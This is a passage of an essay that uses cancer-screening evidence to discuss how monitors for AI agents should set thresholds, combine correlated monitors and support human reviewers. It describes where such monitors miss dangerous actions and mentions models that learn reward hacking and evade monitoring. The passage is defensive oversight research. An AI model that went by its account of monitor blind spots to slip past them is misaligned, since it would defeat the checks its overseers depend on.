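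Patients in ordinary care also differ from trial volunteers. AuntMinnie reports that 61.5% of the 686,011 people in a US registry currently smoked, compared with 48.1% in the trial, and that Lung-RADS scores were higher in the registry even after researchers adjusted for smoking and age. A developer should expect a similar shift when a classifier tuned on one group of users is used to monitor another.

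### Waiting to see whether a nodule grows

The Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial gave radiologists a third option besides positive and negative. *Reduced lung-cancer mortality with volume CT screening in a randomized trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst et al., 2020) reports the main analysis, which covered 13,195 men, nearly all aged 50 to 74, who smoked or had quit within the past ten years. Half were assigned to have CT scans at the start and 1, 3 and 5.5 years later, and the other half had no screening.

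Software measured the volume of each nodule. A man with a clearly suspicious nodule went to a lung specialist. A man with a nodule of intermediate size had an "indeterminate" result and returned for another scan, about three months later if it was his first round. If the volume grows from $V_1$ to $V_2$ in time $t$, the doubling time is

$$T=\frac{t\,\ln 2}{\ln (V_2/V_1)}.$$

A nodule that grows from 100 to 125 cubic millimetres in 90 days, for example, has a doubling time of 280 days. If it is round, its diameter increases only from 5.8 to 6.2 mm, which would be easy to miss on a scan. Measuring volume makes slow growth easier to detect.

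Of 22,600 scans, 9.2% were initially indeterminate. The share was 19.7% in the first round, when radiologists had no earlier scans for comparison, and between 1.9% and 6.7% in later rounds. Many nodules needed no treatment, and 55% of the new ones found in later rounds went away. Only 467 scans (2.1%) led to a referral. Doctors found lung cancer in 203 of these, so precision was 43.5%.

Precision was lower in the American trial, at 3.6%, partly because the researchers counted a scan as positive even if it led only to another scan, whereas de Koning and colleagues counted only referrals. If every NELSON scan that needed any follow-up counted as a flag, precision would be between 8% and 10%, still more than twice the American figure. But the main benefit of the third option was that most people with a doubtful nodule needed only one more scan.

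After ten years, 156 men in the screening group and 206 in the control group had died of lung cancer. The death rate was 24% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 6% to 39%). The American trial had a different control group and included women, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. Among men alone, the American reduction was 8%, according to *Stage- and histology-specific sensitivity for the detection of lung cancer* (2025). The results show that a programme with few referrals can save lives, but neither trial compared waiting with immediate referral.

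Doctors diagnosed 44 cancers between screening rounds, which puts sensitivity at roughly 82%. Comparing this with the American figure of 94% understates the quality of the scans, because gaps of up to two and a half years between rounds gave new cancers more time to appear.

European guidance now includes a version of the third option. *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* advises a repeat scan after three months for new nodules of 30 to 200 cubic millimetres and a referral for larger ones. In the US, Lung-RADS is still the usual standard, and *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) uses its categories to reflect current practice.

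### When a second look is worth the wait

The equivalent for an AI agent is to give the classifier two thresholds. The system allows an action that scores below the lower one, stops the run if the score is above the upper one, and reviews the action further if the score is in between.

The cost rule can be extended to find the thresholds. Let $c$ be the cost of a second look, including the delay, and let $d$ be the harm that a dangerous action does while the check is under way. Suppose for simplicity that the second look always gives the right answer. Its expected cost is then $c+pd$, where $p$ is the probability of danger. As before, stopping at once costs $(1-p)C_{FA}$ on average, and allowing the action costs $p\,C_{miss}$. The second look is the cheapest of the three when

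$$\frac{c}{C_{miss}-d} < p < \frac{C_{FA}-c}{C_{FA}+d}.$$

Suppose wrongly stopping a run costs $500, a second look costs $5, and a dangerous action does $100,000 of harm. If no second look were available, it would be worth stopping a run once the probability of a dangerous action exceeded about 0.5%.

| Harm done during the second look | Probabilities that justify a second look |
|---|---|
| None, because the agent is paused | 0.005% to 99% |
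| 50,000 dollars | 0.01% to 0.98% |
| 99,000 dollars or more | None |

In lung screening $d$ is small, because a tumour with a doubling time of 280 days grows by a quarter in three months and doctors can usually still treat it. An agent that keeps working may do most of its harm before the check is finished, so the comparison with NELSON holds only if the system can pause the agent before the action takes effect.

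Doctors wait between scans to see whether a nodule grows, but a paused agent does nothing, so waiting produces no new evidence about it. The system has to get evidence another way, for example by asking the user whether they wanted the action or by trying the command on a disposable copy of the files.

Waiting works better in offline review of minor misconduct that builds up over many runs. If an agent has twice edited files outside its assigned folder without doing damage, a team can mark it as indeterminate and review its next hundred runs more closely to see whether the behaviour becomes more frequent or more serious.

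A monitor should also present doubtful runs differently from alarms. The NELSON trial's letter to people with indeterminate results, quoted in *Short-term health-related quality of life consequences in a lung cancer CT screening*, said that such small abnormalities were common and were usually a small scar or minor inflammation.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea started a national screening programme for several cancers. It did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered thyroid scans as an extra for 30 to 50 dollars. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) describes the result. By 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was about 15 times the 1993 rate, while the death rate from the disease had not changed.

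Ahn, Kim and Welch attribute the rise to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. A pathologist who examines the tissue finds real cancer cells, so an overdiagnosed case counts as a true positive and raises the test's measured precision, even though the patient gains nothing from the diagnosis.

But treatment can do harm. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that doctors treated nearly all these patients. About two thirds had their whole thyroid removed and needed replacement hormones for life. Of more than 15,000 patients who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disturbs calcium levels, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords.

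A flat death rate does not prove overdiagnosis. Thyroid cancer might have become more common while early treatment prevented exactly enough deaths to hide the increase. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) tested this explanation using the medical records of 5,796 patients. Between 1999 and 2008, tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase in diagnoses. A real epidemic should also have produced more large tumours in people who saw a doctor about symptoms, but the rate of those measuring 30 mm or more did not change. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased either.

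About 62% of the extra cancers had grown slightly beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes, which doctors normally treat as signs of more advanced disease. Grading detections by how serious they looked would therefore not have revealed the problem.

As concern about overdiagnosis grew, diagnoses then fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, and deaths in the population did not rise. This is good evidence that most of the missing diagnoses would not have saved lives, although some thyroid cancers kill slowly and three years may be too short for those deaths to appear.

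Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) think that doctors in Korea may now be overlooking some dangerous thyroid cancers. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, they measured deaths among diagnosed patients instead of in the whole population. The rate fell from 1.94 per 1,000 patient-years for people diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Some of this change is arithmetic, because adding thousands of patients with harmless cancers lowers the average death rate without saving anyone, and removing them raises it again. But a 45% drop in diagnoses would by itself multiply the rate by only about 1.8, and it rose 3.6-fold. Overlooked cancers may explain part of the difference, and so may the shorter follow-up of recent patients.

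The lung trials allow a more direct estimate of overdiagnosis. Screening finds cancers early, so the screened group has more diagnosed cancers at first, and the control group should catch up as its cancers cause symptoms. Any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis. In NELSON, the screened men had 40 more lung cancers than the control group after ten years but only 18 more after eleven. De Koning and colleagues therefore treat 8.9% of the cancers found by screening as an upper limit on overdiagnosis, with wide uncertainty. ecancer reports that researchers at the World Health Organization's cancer agency put overdiagnosis at about 90% for thyroid cancer in Korean women between 2003 and 2007. No randomised trial has shown that thyroid screening works, according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review.

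### Measuring harm prevented instead of true flags

Even when screening works, there are far more true positives than patients who benefit. The American CT scans found 649 lung cancers and prevented about 83 deaths, or roughly one death for every eight true positives. Some of the other patients would have survived without screening, and others died despite it.

A danger classifier can have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose monitors A and B each flag 1,000 runs a month. Reviewers confirm that 900 of monitor A's flagged runs broke a rule, but nearly all the violations are trivial, such as creating a temporary file in the wrong folder, and only two would have caused serious harm. Reviewers confirm only 300 violations among monitor B's flagged runs, but six would have caused serious harm. Monitor A has a precision of 90% and monitor B has 30%, yet monitor B prevents three times as many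 cases of serious harm. A team with targets for confirmed violations would choose monitor A, and could raise its count further by adding more trivial rules.

The best measure would be a randomised trial comparing the number of serious incidents with and without the classifier. For common and mild harms, a developer could switch blocking on for a random half of its users and compare how often each half has to restore deleted files. For rare and severe harms, such a trial is neither practical nor acceptable. The American trial recorded 443 lung cancer deaths in its control group. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, a control group would need about 44 million runs to produce as many dangerous actions, and the developer would have to let them all happen.

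The NELSON trial was far too small to detect the effect that de Koning and colleagues expected screening to have on total deaths, a reduction of only about 2.5%. Deaths from all causes were almost the same in both groups, but this does not mean that screening failed.

Developers can still follow these trials in collecting outcomes independently of the detector. National registries supplied NELSON's data on diagnoses and deaths, including those of men whom the scans had cleared. A similar register for AI agents would record incidents found through user complaints, restored backups and security audits, whether or not the classifier had flagged the run. If confirmed flags rise tenfold but serious incidents in the register do not fall, the extra flags are probably for trivial actions.

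The other is to judge severity by consequences. Reviewers can ask what a flagged action would have done, and can sometimes find out by running it in a sealed copy of the system. Thyroid tumours that had reached nearby lymph nodes looked dangerous, but most were not. Similarly, an agent that writes about "bypassing" a check may only be skipping a slow test, as the user told it to.

Unlike an overdiagnosed tumour, trivial misbehaviour can lead to harm. As the earlier example of reward hacking showed, rewarding small cheats in training can make a model more likely to evade monitoring elsewhere. Doctors now manage some small thyroid cancers by active surveillance, checking them regularly and operating only if they grow. A developer can treat minor violations similarly by recording them, tracking how often they occur in each new model version and fixing whatever encourages them, without stopping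 the user's work each time.

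## Two readers and an AI in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes have compared one reader, two readers, and readers assisted by AI, so they offer good evidence on when a second opinion helps.

In most European programmes, two trained readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), generally without seeing each other's verdict. If both see nothing suspicious, the woman waits for her next invitation. If they disagree, they discuss the scan to reach a consensus, or a third reader decides (arbitration). The programme then recalls women with suspicious scans for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy.

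Arbitration removes many false alarms. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in England. Among women attending their first screening, the first reader wanted to recall 9.6% and the second 8.9%, but the programme recalled 7.5% after arbitration. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have put the rate above 9.6%.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put sensitivity at 83% with two readers and 75% with one. Most of the evidence comes from older film mammograms, and it conflicts on whether a second reader adds false alarms. A second reader helps more when the readers have little experience.

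### Recall rates and missed cancers

Programmes set targets for the share of women they recall. HSC Northern Ireland's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026) lists the UK standard for first screenings, which is an acceptable rate below 9% and a goal of below 7%. Northern Ireland recalled 5.1%. Because these targets are only upper limits, a programme could meet them by overlooking cancers. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* reports that researchers therefore proposed a minimum rate as well.

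An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Screening programmes count these to estimate how many cancers they miss. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed up 99,013 Dutch screenings for two years. Screening found 704 cancers and another 162 were interval cancers, so sensitivity was 704 / 866, or 81%.

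This measure has flaws. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who know about an interval cancer can see it on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases. Many of the others were probably too small to see or had not yet formed. But a slow-growing tumour that readers miss may cause no symptoms before the next screening, and is then counted as detected there. Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which followed British women for 39 months, the first reader's sensitivity was only 44%.

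Interval cancers also take years to count, while the recall rate is available almost at once. This may be why all 11 guidelines in *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* use the recall rate but only seven use the interval cancer rate.

American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, and they recall more women than European radiologists do. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites a 2003 comparison in which recall rates at first screenings ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the US. Two American studies in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* had recall rates two to three times the Swedish average of 3%. Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019) quotes two doctors who put the US false-positive rate at two to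 three times that of some European countries.

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of different recall rates. The Dutch figures come from Coolen and colleagues, the German ones from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the Swedish ones from a trial that Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?* The last two rows are illustrations that assume American radiologists find as many cancers as two Dutch readers.

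| Per 1,000 women screened | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, two readers | 20 | 5.1 | 15 | 3 |
| Netherlands, first reader only | 30 | 6.2 | 23 | 4 |
| Netherlands, either reader | 36 | 7.0 | 29 | 4 |
| Germany, without AI | 38 | 5.7 | 33 | 6 |
| US, at 9% recall | 90 | 7 | 83 | 12 |
| US, at 15% recall | 150 | 7 | 143 | 20 |

Countries differ in the age and cancer risk of the women they screen, so the best comparison is between the two Dutch rows, which cover the same women. The Dutch programme recalled any woman whom either reader flagged, without arbitration. The second reader added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more cancers and 530 more false alarms, or 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. That rate seems reasonable, since 69% of the women in the extra recalls needed only more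 imaging. But the extra invasive cancers were more often low-grade, and some may never have caused harm.

Modelling of English data suggests that recalling more than about 7% of women at first screenings, or about 4% at later ones, finds hardly any more invasive or high-grade cancers.

### The MASAI trial

Reading every scan twice takes a lot of radiologists' time. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of them, chosen at random, had standard double reading.

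For the other half, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, which would cut the average from two readings per scan to 1.1, a 45% reduction. The measured reduction was 44%.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
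|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sensitivity rose even though most scans had only one reader. One likely reason is that the remaining second readings went to the scans most likely to show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the software version used in the trial gave 87% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. Another likely reason is that the software helped with detection. The trial tested both changes together, so it cannot separate their effects.

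The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would let more interval cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading does not miss many more cancers, but the reduction was not statistically significant and is only weak evidence that it misses fewer.

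The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Even without a fall in these interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 74% to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others may be overdiagnosed. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

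### Why the results took until 2026

False alarms are identified soon after screening, because recalled women have more tests. A woman with a missed cancer has the same clear result as a healthy woman until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Sweden invites most women every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so follow-up of the last women to join the study had to continue until about the end of 2024.

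Early results published in 2023 covered 80,033 women. Screening with AI required 44% less reading than double reading and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1. But nobody yet knew how many cancers the single readers had missed.

A developer who cuts back on human review of agent runs will also see the savings long before discovering any dangerous actions that were missed. Agent runs have no scheduled next screening, but a developer can re-examine a random sample of cleared runs six months later, using better monitors and any incident reports received since then.

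The comparison with agents is limited because a radiologist still read every scan in the MASAI trial. If people read only the highest-scoring agent runs, the rest get no human review. Replacing readers entirely is a closer comparison. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines favour AI as an aid to two readers but advise against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low.

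### When the AI is wrong

People tend to follow an automated suggestion even when their own judgement would have been better, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

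| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The comparison is between wrong and correct suggestions, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

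Taib, Partridge and colleagues made that comparison with real software in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The set included 14 cancers that the software had not marked. The median reader found 71% of these (ten of the 14) without the software and 39% (between five and six) with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on these scans when the AI was present.

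Of the harmless scans that the software had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers therefore advise developers to concentrate on reducing misses, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

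Other experiments suggest that false marks can mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. When the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of harmless scans unremarkable, down from 63%. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

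These results are compatible with the benefit in MASAI if the AI marks most cancers. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80% of the cancers that an AI would mark and 71% of those it would miss. With the AI, the radiologist finds 95% of the first group and 39% of the second. (The 80% and 95% are invented.) If the AI marks a share $a$ of all cancers, it helps when

$$0.15\,a > 0.32\,(1-a),$$

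which requires $a$ to be above 68%. With an AI that marks 90% of cancers, the radiologist's overall sensitivity rises from 79% to 89%. With one that marks half, it falls from 76% to 67%.

A monitor for AI agents could be on the right side of this line for familiar kinds of dangerous action and the wrong side for new ones. Developers should therefore test human reviewers together with the monitor, including on dangerous runs the monitor misses.

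Skill may also decline with disuse. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

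Training people about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a 2026 trial that Sánchez also covers, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong suggestions from a language model still made their diagnoses worse. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

A simple precaution is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's verdict, as the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* It also makes sense for human readers to judge a case before they see each other's verdicts, because in another experiment described by Sánchez, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

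### When a second reader helps

A second reader can catch a cancer only if the first reader missed it and the second does not make the same mistake. Let each reader miss a share $m$ of cancers, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that the readers always miss the same cancers. The share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

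The first term is the result for independent readers, and the second is the addition from shared mistakes.

The Dutch data allows a rough estimate of $\rho$. The first reader missed 250 of the 866 known cancers, or 29%. If the second reader was equally good and the misses were independent, both would have missed about 72 of the same cancers. They both missed 168, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. The second reader found 33% of the cancers that the first had missed, instead of the expected 71%.

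Much of this correlation comes from the tumours rather than the readers, because nobody can find a tumour that does not show on the scan. If only a quarter of the interval cancers were visible, the second reader found about 64% of the visible cancers that the first had missed, compared with about 83% if the two readers had been independent.

Human readers and AI seem to make partly different mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI and the first human reader had almost the same sensitivity, 68.3% and 68.6%, with the AI's threshold set to match the reader's false-alarm rate. Yet the AI gave its top score to 40% of the interval cancers, which the screening programme had missed. About a tenth of all scans get the top score, so it would not justify recalling a woman on its own, but it could be a reason to check her scan again.

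Some programmes have used AI as an independent reader to take advantage of this. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan for discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this found more cancers than two radiologists alone. One radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

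### Two monitors built from similar models

A developer might run two AI monitors and flag an action if either classifies it as dangerous. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones (both numbers are invented). The table assumes that the two monitors' misses are as correlated as their false alarms.

| Correlation between the monitors' errors | Dangerous actions that both miss | False-alarm rate if either can flag |
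|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |

If the monitors are independent, adding a second monitor reduces misses by four fifths. If their misses have a correlation of 0.9, it reduces them by less than a tenth. In the worst case, the misses are highly correlated but the false alarms are independent, so the second monitor nearly doubles the false alarms and catches almost nothing new.

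Requiring both monitors to agree before blocking an action lowers sensitivity, as with intrusion alarms. If the monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.9, it would also cut the false-alarm rate only from 1% to 0.9%. A second monitor that is similar to the first therefore adds little, whether blocking an action takes a flag from either monitor or from both. The same applies when a slower monitor checks only the actions that a faster one has flagged, as in Claude Code. The slower monitor can remove false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the faster one, but it cannot catch dangerous actions that the faster one missed.

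Two copies of one model with different instructions probably have highly correlated errors, because they learned from the same data and may lack the same knowledge. Models from different developers may differ more, but they can still share training data, and both will miss a dangerous step that is absent from the record they read. A monitor that checks the agent's effects on files and accounts gives a more independent view than another model that reads the same record.

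Developers should choose a second monitor by how many of the first monitor's misses it catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The most accurate monitor may not catch the most. Suppose the first monitor misses 200 of 1,000 dangerous actions. A second monitor with 80% sensitivity would catch only 16 of those 200 if the two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.9. A monitor with 50% sensitivity would catch 100 if its misses were independent of the first monitor's.

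This is hard to measure with few real examples. If the first monitor catches 80% of 50 known dangerous actions, only ten remain for comparing candidates for the second. A developer can add synthetic cases, but similar monitors may do equally well on these and still miss the same real ones.

A human reviewer has the advantage of reading differently from an AI monitor, but may lose it by reading the monitor's explanation first. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as airport baggage screeners do. A developer can have reviewers record their verdicts before seeing the monitor's score and explanation, then send disagreements to another person. If reviewers almost never disagree with the monitor, the developer can test them on runs where the monitor is known to be wrong.

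## Baggage screeners who almost never see a threat

Airport screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs, typically spending three to five seconds on each image. Real weapons are extremely rare. People who review runs flagged by a danger classifier are in a similar position. The prevalence of danger among those runs is the classifier's precision, which was about 1 in 1,100 in the invented example used earlier. A classifier that raises many false alarms may therefore make reviewers worse at recognising the dangerous runs it flags.

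### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images somewhat like those that airport screeners see. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

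The rarity of each kind of target matters too. Players of a baggage-screening phone game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone who sees agents break minor rules every day might likewise overlook a serious kind of violation that almost never occurs.

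### Discrimination and willingness to say yes

A searcher may miss a target because it is hard to tell apart from harmless objects, or because the searcher wants a lot of evidence before reporting a target. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

In its simplest version, each image gives the searcher some amount of evidence $x$ that a target is present. Across harmless images, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across images with a target, the distribution has the same shape but a higher mean, $d'$. The searcher says yes whenever $x$ exceeds a criterion $k$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are

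$$s = 1-\Phi(k-d'), \qquad f = 1-\Phi(k).$$

A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. A higher $k$ means less willingness to say yes, which lowers both $s$ and $f$. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, the two can be calculated from a searcher's results:

$$d' = z(s)-z(f), \qquad k=-z(f).$$

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with photographs of everyday objects, asking people to look for tools. The last two columns of the table come from applying these formulas to the average error rates of the ten people who did the standard version of the task.

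| Images with a tool | Missed | False alarms | Criterion $k$ | Discrimination $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Misses tripled although discrimination did not change. People became less willing to say yes.

This can be a sensible response to rarity. For an ideal observer, who follows the cost rule given earlier, the best criterion at prevalence $\pi$ is

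$$k = \frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}\right).$$

Suppose $d'$ is 3.7 and both errors are equally bad. The ideal observer then misses 3% of targets when half of the images contain one, and 21% when 2% of the images do. But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer at 2% prevalence again misses 3%. A searcher who says yes less often because bombs are rare is making a mistake when a miss could mean a bomb on a plane.

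Searchers also have to decide when to stop looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects before answering no when targets are rare. Lowering the criterion for answering yes would not help them find a target they never looked at. A reviewer who stops halfway through an agent's transcript has the same problem.

Stopping a search early and being unwilling to say yes are partly separate problems. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. Searchers raised more false alarms, as the theory predicts, but did not say yes any faster. Researchers also disagree about how much early stopping explains. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping is not the cause when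 the display is moving.

### Were the misses just hasty key presses?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many searchers had seen the target but pressed the "no" key out of habit. They gave another ten people a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, this group missed 27% of the tools at first but only 10% after corrections. Their miss rate was also 10% when a tenth of the images contained a tool and 4% when half did, but these differences were not statistically significant.

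Searchers in this experiment took less than three seconds per image on average. Radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explained many of the radiologists' misses. They thought haste might explain misses in baggage screening, where decisions are quick, and recommended letting screeners reverse the conveyor belt to check a bag again.

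Later experiments showed that hasty responses only partly explain the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews work by Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe in which searchers could correct an answer or had to confirm it. Neither step removed the effect in difficult searches.

Trained staff also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport officers five sets of images, with few threats in every set except the fourth, which had many. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers detected threats better in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, the officers became better at telling threats from harmless items, as well as more willing to report a threat.

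Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), describes a test of 71 professional screeners. They detected a larger share of threats when half of the bags contained one than when one in eight did, but also raised more false alarms. The difference grew during the first 20 minutes, even though the screeners knew from the start how common threats were. Telling reviewers how common dangerous cases are may therefore do little to counteract what they learn from hundreds of harmless ones.

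The same test exposed a weakness of $d'$, which rated the screeners as better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones when threats were rarer. Buser considers this implausible. The formula assumes that evidence varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags, but it varies more for dangerous ones because weapons come in many shapes. $d_a$, a version that allows for this, gives more plausible results.

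### Known cancers in a clinic's normal flow

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, where a miss harms nobody. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing that the case was a test.

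Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing that they were in a study. Half of the cases were cancers, and the radiologists missed 12% of them on average, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to an expert who expected to find some.

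The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists were not making decisions about real patients, and they knew someone was measuring their performance. Evans and colleagues argue that these differences should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful than in the clinic, but being observed could also have made them search harder. The researchers could not run a fairer comparison, because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

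False positives were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the session (27%), though the difference was not statistically significant. By the formula above, $d'$ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so unwillingness to say yes does not fully explain the extra misses. Early stopping may explain some of the rest.

Other medical experiments have found that prevalence has little or no effect. David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no change in the AUROC. But the AUROC measures how well radiologists distinguish positive cases from negative ones, and it can stay the same even if they miss more cancers because they have become less willing to say yes. When Gur's team re-examined the data, they found the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low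 prevalence even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

### Rarity, tiredness and workload

Reviewers might also miss threats because they have worked too long or have too many cases to read. These causes are easy to confuse with the rarity of threats, because a reviewer with a long queue of false alarms faces all three.

Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a way to limit the effects of tiredness in a very large randomised trial of English breast screening, published in 2016. Two readers usually read a batch of mammograms in the same order, so both may be tired by the last ones. In the trial, the second reader of some batches worked in the opposite order, so that any lapses from tiredness would affect different women. This did not increase the number of cancers found. The result does not contradict Evans and colleagues, because cancers were equally rare in either order.

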